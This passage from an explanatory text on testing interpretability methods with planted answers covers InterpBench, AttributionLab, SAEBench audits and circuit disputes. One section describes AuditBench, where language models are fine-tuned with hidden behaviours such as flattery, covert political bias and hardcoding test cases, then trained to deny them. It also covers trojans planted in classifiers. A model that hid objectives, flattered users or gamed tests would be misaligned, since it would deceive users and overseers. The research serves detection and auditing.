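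- *Swap a component outside the circuit.* This happens only in the new transformer. The loss penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base input.
- *Swap nothing.* The loss penalises wrong answers on the base input.

An earlier version of the method had no penalty for components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues show why the penalty is needed with a circuit that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which is supposed to belong to the circuit. We can fill in the details by having that component, *A*, compute 3*x* + 2, while *B* computes *x*, *C* computes −*x*, and the network outputs the sum of all three.

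This network always gives the right answer because *B* and *C* cancel. It also passes the test on *A*. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, swapping *A* changes its value to 14, while *B* and *C* keep their base values of 1 and −1. The sum is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the circuit predicts. But swapping *B* gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, when the correct answer for the base is 5. *B* affects the output, although it plays no part in the answer key. The benchmark would therefore mark a method wrong for correctly reporting *B*. The extra penalty pushes training away from such solutions, so that the answer key describes the network more accurately.

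InterpBench contains 86 of these models. In 85, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. In the other, it is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 works out who received something in a sentence. The new transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two, so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until the models passed every swap test on held-out data, which usually took one to eight hours on one graphics processor.

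The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network, but each model is still very small and performs a single task. The training may also favour some methods over others. Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC, a method based on interventions, beat two methods that rely on gradients. They noted that their models had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfection, and that this could explain the weaker results. A researcher who uses InterpBench to compare the two types of method should therefore repeat the comparison on networks trained in another way. The benchmark suits claims about finding circuits of whole attention heads and layers. Gupta and colleagues did not use it to test SAEs, because the models have too few features.

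### Small networks trained on an algorithmic task

Researchers can also train a small network on a task with an exact rule, such as reversing a string, and let training determine the mechanism. They then know the correct output for every input, but they still have to work out how the network produces it. If they use the same kind of method they want to test, the test is circular.

Knowing the rule for a task does not reliably tell us what mechanism a trained network uses to perform it. The paper that introduced RASP compared the attention patterns in RASP programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, the similarity varied, and for string reversal the patterns matched only in part. A method that failed to find the program's pattern in such a network might therefore be correct, because the network might not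 use that pattern.

A trained network may not have learned the intended rule properly. One test in XAI-Units uses inputs for which zero is informative, such as a heart rate. On this test, Lee and colleagues found that six of seven attribution methods had almost no error on the handmade networks but errors of 0.22 to 0.35 on the trained ones. The trained networks also made much worse predictions, so the answer key no longer described them accurately, and some of the apparent error may not have come from the attribution methods.

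Small trained networks are most useful for testing claims about mechanisms that training produces, since nobody chose the mechanism to suit a method. They also take little enough compute that researchers can train them many times with different seeds. But researchers have to establish the correct answer independently, for example by analyzing the weights mathematically.

### Trojans and behaviours planted in real networks

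The least artificial option is to take a network trained for ordinary use and add a known behavior to it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with *trojans*, which are planted associations between a trigger and an unexpected output. They gave a standard image classifier 12 trojans of three types. Four responded to a small patch, so that a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the network answer "bullfrog". Four responded to a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans. Four responded to an ordinary object, so that the network labeled a picture containing a fork "cicada".

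Casper and colleagues planted the trojans by training the network for two more passes through its data, with a few altered examples mixed in. They altered about one image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. The network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patches worked at least 92% of the time and the styles at least 82%, but the objects only 31% to 43%.

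One study tested 16 saliency methods on pictures that already contained a patch, and most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at highlighting it. The study also tested methods that generate images to reveal what triggers an output. Participants chose which of eight candidate triggers the images resembled. These methods were more useful but left much room for improvement. Choosing from eight candidates is also much easier than finding an unknown flaw without a list.

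More recently, researchers have planted behaviours in language models. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an *auditing game* in which four teams searched a model for a hidden objective, and three found it. People can't play such a game again once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *AuditBench* and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming problems by hardcoding the test cases.

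The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B by training the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. The weaker version of this training only showed the model good evasive answers, while the stronger version also penalised confessions.

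The agent could chat with a model and use one extra tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Tools that look inside the model raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group. On models with the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. A benchmark with only the easier group would have suggested that these tools help.

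Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training. The match between a tool and the planting method also matters. The most successful tool prompted the model to continue raw text. It found the behaviour in 87% of runs on the easier group, which had learned the behaviour from raw text.

A planted behaviour gives an incomplete answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail. The benchmark can measure how often a method finds the planted behaviour, but not how many of its other findings are false.

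A low score can reflect a weakly planted behaviour as well as a weak method. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a small language model to give a fixed response to a trigger word, and one version did so more reliably. They then measured how much of each explanation fell on the trigger. A method that removes one input at a time scored 1.00 on the more reliable version and 0.08 on the other.

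### Traces left by narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually plant behaviours by *narrow fine-tuning*, further training on data about one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to detect. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first few token positions, they then averaged the difference in activations across the texts.

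The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to that subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the difference translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers added it to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about baking cakes.

The tests covered 33 planted models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An AI agent with these results and five prompts identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces, so the traces seem to come from narrow training data rather than from fine-tuning itself.

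Minder and colleagues think the models overfit. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always favoring baking. When they removed this constant shift, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data reduced the traces. Adding one unrelated text for every ten documents already made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. But mixing in unrelated text can also weaken the planted behaviour. One small Llama model lost its traces at the lowest proportion of unrelated text, but it also learned the false facts less well. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

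This is strong evidence against using narrowly trained models to test methods that compare a model before and after training, but weaker evidence against using them to test methods that examine only the finished model. In AuditBench, SAEs gave the agent little help on any type of model, so the presence of traces doesn't guarantee that every tool will detect them. The findings may still help explain why the models trained on documents were easier to audit. All the documents were about the planted behaviour, whereas half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary. The two groups differed in other ways too, so AuditBench can't show how much mixing in ordinary conversations mattered.

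### Matching the case to the claim

The invented team from the previous section, which says its method finds a direction for a speaker's uncertainty, could start with synthetic activations. It could plant one direction for uncertainty and another for sentence length, make the two features fire together, and check whether the method returns a mixture. That would test its main worry about the difference-of-means proxy. A compiled transformer would be less useful because its features don't overlap. If the method passed, the team could fine-tune a language model to behave differently when a speaker is unsure, with plenty of unrelated text in the training data, and test whether the method finds a direction that controls the new behaviour. The team would still need to intervene on the original model.

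| Test case | What the researcher knows | What is unrealistic | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations (SynthSAEBench) | Every feature, and when and how strongly it fires | No computation; features are directions by design | A method recovers features, or beats a rival, under a stated generator |
| Handmade or compiled networks (XAI-Units, Tracr) | Every weight and the full algorithm | Very regular weights, many of them zero | A method's code works; a method fails on a particular behaviour |
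| Networks trained to follow a circuit (InterpBench) | Which components should do what | Tiny models with one task; very small gradients | A method finds circuits made of whole components |
| Small networks trained on an algorithmic task | The correct output for every input | Small size and a single exact task | A method explains a learned mechanism, if someone has established it independently |
| Real networks with planted trojans or behaviours (AuditBench) | One behaviour and how it got there | Narrow training can leave obvious traces | A method helps to find behaviours planted in a stated way |

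## Checking that the model uses the planted answer

A network trained on a dataset with a planted answer may not use that answer, because it can learn any property that predicts the labels well. Researchers who score an interpretability method against the generator's records are therefore assuming that the network learned what they planted. They have to check this assumption for a trained network, but it is safe for synthetic activations, because the planted features are in the numbers that the method receives.

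### Squares, circles and a second cue

Suppose a researcher generates pictures of squares and circles and trains a network to tell them apart. A small grey mark accidentally appears in the corner of every picture of a square, but in no picture of a circle. The network classifies every picture correctly. The researcher then uses a saliency method to identify which pixels mattered and scores the result against an answer key that lists the shape.

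| The network depends on | The method highlights | Score against the key | Truth about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | Right | Right |
| Shape | Mark | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mark | Shape | Right | Wrong |
| Mark | Mark | Wrong | Right |

In the last two rows, the key describes the data correctly but not the network. The third row is more dangerous because few people investigate a good score. If every network in the study had learned the mark, a method that highlights any large object would score higher than one that identifies what the network uses.

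In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that learned only part of the intended answer. Their dataset had two pictures, one per class. One showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other showed a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then tested it on the central objects and the edge objects separately. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the edge objects but fell to 50%, or chance level, on the central ones. Because the dataset was so small, the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

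Zhang and colleagues connect the problem to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information. This can happen without a stray mark. A network could recognise squares by their corners or by their straight sides, and its accuracy wouldn't show which it used.

### Designing the network with the data

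AttributionLab avoids the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. In its main task, the network reports which of several colours covers the most pixels. The network uses ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, to recognise a colour in three steps:

1. For a whole number *x*, ReLU(*x* − *i*) − ReLU(*x* − *i* − 1) equals 1 if *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise.
2. Subtracting the result for *i* = *N* from the result for *i* = *N* − 1 gives 1 only if *x* is exactly *N*.
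3. The network does this for a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The answer is 1 only if all three values match.

Later layers count the matching pixels. All pixels in a coloured patch therefore affect the output equally, so the answer key is correct for the network as well as the data.

This let Zhang and colleagues trace failures to their causes. Integrated gradients, a method that explains an output relative to a reference picture, failed with a black reference, a common default, but passed when the reference matched the dark grey background. Another method, DeepSHAP, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they counted for or against the answer.

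As with other handmade networks, a failure is stronger evidence than a pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. InterpBench uses strict interchange intervention training, a compromise between building a network by hand and training one in the ordinary way.

### Making the planted cue necessary

Another option is to train the network normally but make high accuracy impossible without the planted cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) does this by modifying natural data. It illustrates the procedure with a researcher who adds a watermark to X-rays labelled for cancer.

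The researcher first weakens the existing signals by keeping each label with probability *r* and flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the original picture now has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. The researcher then adds the watermark to every picture whose new label is "cancer". A network that scores well above that limit must be using the watermark.

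If *r* is 0.7, the limit is 70%. A network that scores 90% must use the watermark, but it may use medical signs too. If *r* is 0.5, nothing in the original pictures predicts the new labels, so a nearly perfect network must rely almost entirely on the watermark. A classifier that ignores the watermark could score slightly above the limit by luck, but it is very unlikely to score far above it. On 200 test pictures with a limit of 50%, it has about a 0.3% chance of getting 120 or more right.

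The answer key also has to allow for a network using the absence of a cue. Suppose pictures in one class have a watermark at the top and those in the other have one at the bottom. A network can recognise the second class by the empty space at the top, and a method that highlights this space is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore include in the key every region that any of the changes to the images could affect.

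Researchers found a flaw in an earlier dataset of dog and bird pictures. Its designers had matched the background perfectly to the label and treated the background as the correct explanation. But a network trained on these pictures was highly accurate with either the background or the animal alone, so its accuracy didn't show that the background was the correct explanation.

Zhou and colleagues then trained 100 networks to distinguish similar bird species, with *r* at 0.5 and one planted change per network, such as a blur or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct saliency map for these networks should give nearly all of its credit to the altered region, but none of the five methods did so consistently. SHAP did best, giving the region 69% of the credit on average when the region covered 40% of the picture. A random map would have given it 40%.

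The guarantee covers only the region of the picture where the network gets its information, not which pixels within that region matter or how the network processes them, so it can't validate a claim about a circuit.

### Intervening to confirm dependence

Researchers who can't redesign the network or the training data can still change the inputs. For the squares and circles, the most useful test pictures are a square without the mark and a circle with it. A network that depends only on shape will classify both correctly, and one that depends only on the mark will get both wrong.

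A network may also use both cues. It could then classify pictures correctly with either cue alone, as the dog-and-bird network did. Pictures in which the cues conflict show which one the network follows. The weaker cue may never change the final answer, so the researcher should also measure how much it changes the scores that determine the answer.

The edited pictures shouldn't contain anything the network never saw in training. Otherwise, the output may change because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the deleted part didn't matter. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving their handmade network extra channels that responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours. They then ranked saliency methods with a common test called insertion, which adds pixels to a picture in order of their supposed importance and measures how the output changes. The correlation between this ranking and the true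 ranking was 0.42 without the extra channels and 0.02 with them. In the squares-and-circles study, copying the mark exactly from a square onto a circle would be safer than covering parts of the picture with black.

### Unrelated variables that matter

Even when researchers know exactly what a network computes, they can disagree about which inputs are important. One cause is a *suppressor variable*, which has no association with the label on its own but improves predictions by helping the model cancel noise. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, give the example of background pixels that show how brightly lit a photograph is. A model can use them to correct the brightness of the object in the foreground.

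In a simple invented version, a patch of the picture is one unit brighter if an object is present. Lighting adds either 0 or 2 units to the brightness of both the patch, *x*₁, and the background, *x*₂. The four combinations of object presence and lighting are equally common.

| Object present | Lighting | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
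| No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The background is 0 half the time and 2 half the time, whether or not there is an object, so it can't predict the label by itself. The best cut-off on *x*₁ alone gets three of the four cases right. The rule "yes if *x*₁ − *x*₂ exceeds 0.5" gets all four right, and it gives the background a weight as large as the patch's, with the opposite sign.

Clark and colleagues count an input as important only if it has a statistical association with the label or the designer built in such an association. By that definition, a method that gives *x*₂ any credit is wrong. But in the third row, changing *x*₂ from 2 to 0 raises the difference from 0 to 2 and flips the answer to "yes", so a method should give *x*₂ some credit if "important" means that changing the input can change the output.

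The right definition depends on the claim. Someone looking for signs of a disease in X-rays wants the inputs associated with the disease, but someone who wants to know what could make this network fail has to include the lighting. Claims about how a network works usually need the second definition, and a benchmark built on the first will penalise some true reports about the network. Clark and colleagues also note that a model may use only some of the planted pixels, and that an explanation naming only those should count as equally correct. Their metrics reduce the penalty for such omissions but don't remove it.

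Suppressors also affect probes. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two neurons, a probe for the object can have the weights (1, −1), even though adding an object changes the activations by (1, 0). The difference of means between pictures with and without an object is also (1, 0), so its cosine with the probe's direction is only 0.71. Both directions are correct, because the probe's direction is good for reading the property from the activations and the difference of means describes how the property changes them.

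### The dispute over group multiplication

Claims about mechanisms are harder to check than claims about inputs, even on an exact mathematical task. Three teams studied the same kind of small network and gave three different accounts of how it works.

The networks learned to combine *permutations*, which are ways of rearranging a list. A list of five items has 120 permutations, and doing two in a row always gives another permutation of the list. This operation is called multiplication, and the permutations together with it form a *group* called S₅. Each network has one hidden layer, receives two permutations and has to output their product. Researchers know the correct answer for all 14,400 pairs.

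Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each permutation can be written as a matrix in such a way that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. Such a set of matrices is called a *representation*. For inputs *a* and *b*, the proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them to get the matrix for the product *ab*.
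3. For each possible answer *c*, multiply this by the inverse of *c*'s matrix and add up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when *c* is the correct answer.

The simplest representation uses 5 × 5 matrices of zeros and ones. The sum of the diagonal is the number of items that a permutation leaves in place, which is five only if nothing moves. The network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely used a 1 × 1 representation that records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and a 4 × 4 version of the 5 × 5 representation, whose diagonal sum is always one lower.

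Several results supported the matrix account. The totals it predicts explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The input weights fitted the two representations almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the 4 × 4 matrix of the product, the loss (a measure of error) rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing. But this part accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons concerned.

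Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the inputs to nearly every neuron took only a few values, which depended on the *coset* a permutation belonged to. A coset here is a set of permutations with something in common, such as all those that move item 1 to place 5.

A simplified neuron shows how this can work. Suppose the network has to perform permutation *y* and then permutation *x*, and the neuron checks whether item 1 ends up in place 5. It assigns the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to the five places. It takes the value of the place whose item *x* moves to place 5, and subtracts the value of the place where *y* puts item 1. If the result is zero, the two places are the same, so item 1 ends up in place 5. Twenty-five such checks, one for each combination of item and place, identify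 the product. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so the network needs extra neurons with the signs reversed to detect them.

The two accounts are hard to distinguish using only the network's outputs. Suppose the correct product arranges the items as 2 3 1 5 4 and a wrong answer arranges them as 2 3 1 4 5. The two arrangements agree in three places, so they share three of the 25 cosets. The diagonal total for the 5 × 5 matrices is also three. These two numbers are always equal, so outputs that follow one will follow the other. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between shared cosets and diagonal totals, and argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits theirs equally well. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 case.

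Stander and colleagues also ran interventions on 128 networks. If the network only has to distinguish zero from nonzero results, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because negative results would no longer be lost. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. They consider this strong evidence for their account, since the matrix account does not predict this.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues hadn't explained how ReLU could multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had left much of the output step unexplained. Wu and colleagues found that the network's weights contain a small set of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. For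 the 4 × 4 representation, these are five evenly spaced vectors. Each neuron handles one pair of them, and covering every pair takes at least 25 neurons. Input weights have this structure exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions.

The new account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size. According to Wu and colleagues, the rarer one needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the more common one.

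To test their account, Wu and colleagues used it to prove that a network must be accurate:

1. They built an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. They calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any wrong one.
3. They calculated the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. They counted the input pairs for which the lead was larger than this difference. The real network must answer these correctly.

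A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy in less time than trying every input. On 100 networks trained on S₅, a proof based on one explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. Many of those departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify. A similar proof based on cosets gave no guarantee for any network.

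Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account couldn't be true, and the results went in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that they didn't was only weak evidence for it.

The proofs have the opposite weakness, because a failed proof may only mean that the researchers translated the explanation badly. A tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but it doesn't exclude another explanation that would give an equally tight guarantee. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though they had every weight and every possible input.

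### Explanations that fit equally well

More evidence helped to separate the accounts of group multiplication, but the usual tests can't always separate competing explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list and test all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

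The study's first search method was to find circuits that reproduce the network's output on their own, then work out what each neuron in a circuit computes. Many circuits reproduced the output without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. The second method was to start with an algorithm and use interchange interventions to test which neurons carry out its steps. More than one algorithm matched perfectly, and the same algorithm matched in several places in the network.

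One circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a network takes inputs *A* and *B* and computes *h*₁ = *A* + *B* and *h*₂, which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The network answers "yes" if *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ exceeds 0.5.

| *A*, *B* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | no |

One interpretation is that *h*₁ computes "at least one input is 1", with both 1 and 2 counting as true, and the output step combines this with *h*₂. Another is that *h*₁ computes XOR, with only 1 counting as true, and the output step copies it. Both interpretations fit every row, but they differ on where the network computes XOR.

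An intervention can distinguish the two interpretations here. If we run the network on (0, 0) but give *h*₁ its value from (1, 1), the result is 2 and the network answers "yes", as the first interpretation predicts. The second predicts "no". In the networks that Méloux and colleagues searched, however, several algorithms were consistent with every interchange intervention in the test, so the test could not identify a unique explanation of those networks.

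The study shows that an explanation can score perfectly on these tests without being unique. It doesn't show how many rival explanations a language model would have, because the networks were tiny and the explanations were built from logic gates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the allowed forms of explanation if rivals arise because those forms are too flexible, and using more targeted interventions if the cause is overdetermination.

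### A short checking procedure

1. Before training, list everything in the data that could predict the label, including missing cues. Train a simple classifier on each cue alone. Any cue that works well is a rival to the planted answer.
2. Vary the rivals independently of the label, or limit the accuracy that a network can reach without the planted cue.
3. Test every trained network on inputs in which the cues conflict, using only values that appeared in training. Repeat this for each seed, since Chughtai and colleagues found that the seed alone could change which representations a network learned.
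4. Decide whether "important" means associated with the label or able to change the output, and score suppressor variables accordingly.
5. For a claim about a mechanism, write down a rival account and find an intervention for which the two predict different results. Run the same intervention on a network that is known to lack the mechanism, such as one with random weights.
6. Score the interpretability method only on networks that pass these checks, using a pass rule set before seeing the scores. If several explanations still fit a network equally well, accept any of them as correct.

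## Choosing and validating a proxy for what cannot be observed

A team that studies uncertainty or deception in an ordinary language model has no planted answer to check against, so it needs a proxy.

Some proxies are objects that the researcher builds and treats as the real thing, such as a direction, a dictionary or a set of labelled examples. Others are scores that estimate the quality of a method's output when nobody can check that output directly. In the table below, only the proxy in the last row is a score.

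| Proxy | What it stands in for | What the researcher assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Probe or difference-of-means direction | The direction in which the model represents a property | The examples differ in that property and in nothing else that the model represents |
| Supervised dictionary | The model's own features for a task | The model works with the attributes that the researcher chose |
| Human concept labels | The concepts in a model's representation | The labels are correct, and the model divides up the world as people do |
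| Role-played lies | Lies that a model tells in order to mislead | The same thing happens inside the model in both cases |
| Benchmark score | The quality of an SAE | Better SAEs get higher scores |

### Testing a constructed object

Researchers can test a constructed object before they rely on it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a *supervised dictionary*, which is a set of directions built with the help of labels. They studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name, the giver's name and which of the two comes first. They then built a dictionary whose directions correspond to the values of these attributes, and tested it in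 three ways:

- *Reconstruction.* They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's version of them. The model should still complete the sentence correctly. If it keeps only what the dictionary leaves out, it should do badly.
- *Control.* They exchanged a few of the dictionary's directions to change, for example, the recipient's name. The output should change as much as it does when the whole activation comes from a sentence with the new name.
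- *Interpretation.* Each direction should be active when its attribute has the right value, and its effect on the output should fit that meaning.

The dictionary did well on all three tests, so Makelov and colleagues used it as the standard for judging SAEs. The SAEs found interpretable features but were worse than the dictionary at controlling the model. When two attributes were at the same place in the network, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger one, even if it was only slightly stronger. It also tended to split an attribute with two values into many features that had no clear meaning.

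The three tests are informative because a bad choice of attributes could have failed them. But a different set of attributes might also pass, and an SAE that used that set would look wrong if researchers expected it to match the first. The control test for SAEs therefore does not depend on what the features mean. For each sentence, a search picks the features that best produce the change. An SAE that divides the task up differently can still do well, so poor control is stronger evidence against it than a failure to match the chosen attributes.

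### What a cosine of 0.9 is worth

The invented team from earlier compared its method's direction with a proxy, a difference of means, and got a cosine of 0.9. The team wants to know the cosine between its direction and the one the model uses for a speaker's uncertainty. How well 0.9 estimates this cosine depends on how close the proxy is to the model's direction.

Suppose the cosine between proxy and truth is 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. The method's direction is about 26 degrees from the proxy. The angle between method and truth can then be anything from 11 degrees (37 − 26) to 63 degrees (37 + 26), so their cosine lies between about 0.46 and 0.98. In general, if the two known cosines are *a* and *b*, the third lies between

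*ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

Here that is 0.72 − 0.26 and 0.72 + 0.26.

Both ends of the range can occur in practice. In the earlier case, the unsure speakers use longer sentences. Suppose the average activation for the unsure set is 4 units further along the uncertainty direction than the average for the confident set, and 3 units further along a perpendicular direction for sentence length. The difference of means is then (4, 3), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the true uncertainty direction, (1, 0).

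| Direction found | Uncertainty part | Length part | Cosine with proxy | Cosine with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly length | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Mostly uncertainty | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The true direction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The first two directions both score 0.9, so the team can't tell them apart by score. The correct direction would score only 0.8, so any direction that scores 0.9 must include some of the proxy's error. If the team kept adjusting its method until the cosine reached 1, the method would find the proxy's direction, with all of its error.

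On a real model, nobody would know the figure of 0.8. The team could estimate a comparable figure by planting an uncertainty direction in synthetic activations, or it could improve the proxy by writing its sentences in pairs of equal length. The length component would then shrink towards zero, and the difference of means would move towards (4, 0). If length was the only other difference between the two sets, a cosine of 0.9 with that proxy would be close to a cosine of 0.9 with the truth.

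### Four checks on a score

A score needs testing too, and each of these checks can expose a different fault:

1. *An oracle should score at the top.* An oracle is an artificial perfect solution, which researchers can usually build only where they planted the answer. If ordinary solutions beat it, the score rewards something else.
2. *Negative controls should score near the floor.* These are questions that a method has no means of answering, such as whether a feature it never learned is present. The floor itself has to be measured, because a probe can often do better than chance on activations that have passed through random weights.
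3. *Damaged versions should score lower.* The researcher takes a good solution and scrambles one part of it. If the score stays the same, it doesn't depend on that part.
4. *The score should track the truth where the truth is known.* This needs many solutions of intermediate quality. A score can tell a perfect solution from a broken one and still put ordinary solutions in the wrong order.

In the team's example, the cosine with the proxy fails the oracle check, because the true direction scores only 0.8.

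### What SAEBench measures

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applies these checks most thoroughly. It audits the general quality measures in SAEBench, the standard suite of tests for SAEs. Chanin had helped create both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench.

An SAE has two halves. The encoder decides how active each dictionary entry is on a given input, and the decoder stores the direction that belongs to each entry. Researchers call the entries *latents*. The audit covers these measures:

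- *Sparse probing* picks the *k* latents that say most about a label, such as whether a text is in French, and trains a probe on those alone. High accuracy with a small *k* means that a few latents capture the concept. A newer version uses 113 datasets instead of five.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a probe that has learned a bias. For example, it might have learned to recognise a profession from examples in which everyone in that profession is a man. The test deletes the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much this repairs the probe. If the biased probe is 60% accurate on balanced data, an unbiased one is 90% accurate, and the deletion brings the first up to 75%, the score is 0.5.
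- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one probe for each of four professions. For each profession, it deletes the *N* latents whose loss most damages that probe. The score is the fall in that probe's accuracy minus the average fall in the other three. If one probe loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.
- *Automated interpretation* asks a language model to describe what activates a latent. A second language model then predicts from the description where the latent will be active.
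- *RAVEL* edits latents to change one fact about an entity, such as which country a city is in, and checks that other facts about it stay the same.

All of these are plausible signs of a good SAE. None of them compares the SAE with the true features.

### What happened when the truth was known

Chanin therefore rebuilt sparse probing, TPP and SCR on SynthSAEBench, where the features are known. He left out automated interpretation, which needs real text, and RAVEL, which needs a language model to intervene on. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The sparse probing tasks were to detect a planted feature or a combination of two or three. TPP used groups of four features with the same parent in place of four professions, and SCR used pairs of features from different family trees.

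He measured the true quality of each SAE in two ways. The first, which we can call the direction match, pairs the learned directions with the planted ones and averages the cosines of the pairs. The second is an F1 score for whether latents are active when the matching features are present. He counted a measure as successful if it tracked either of these scores.

He also needed an oracle and negative controls. The oracle's decoder contained the first 4,096 planted directions, and its encoder returned the exact strength of each of those features. He assumed that an SAE with 4,096 latents would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features, so he ran the same tests on rarer ones as negative controls.

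The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the direction match across the 35 SAEs. A value of 1 means both put the SAEs in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The correlation should be close to 0 for the negative controls.

| Test | Low setting (*k* = 1 or *N* = 10) | Middle setting (*k* = 4 or *N* = 100) | High setting (*k* = 16 or *N* = 500) |
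|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, negative control | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, negative control | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

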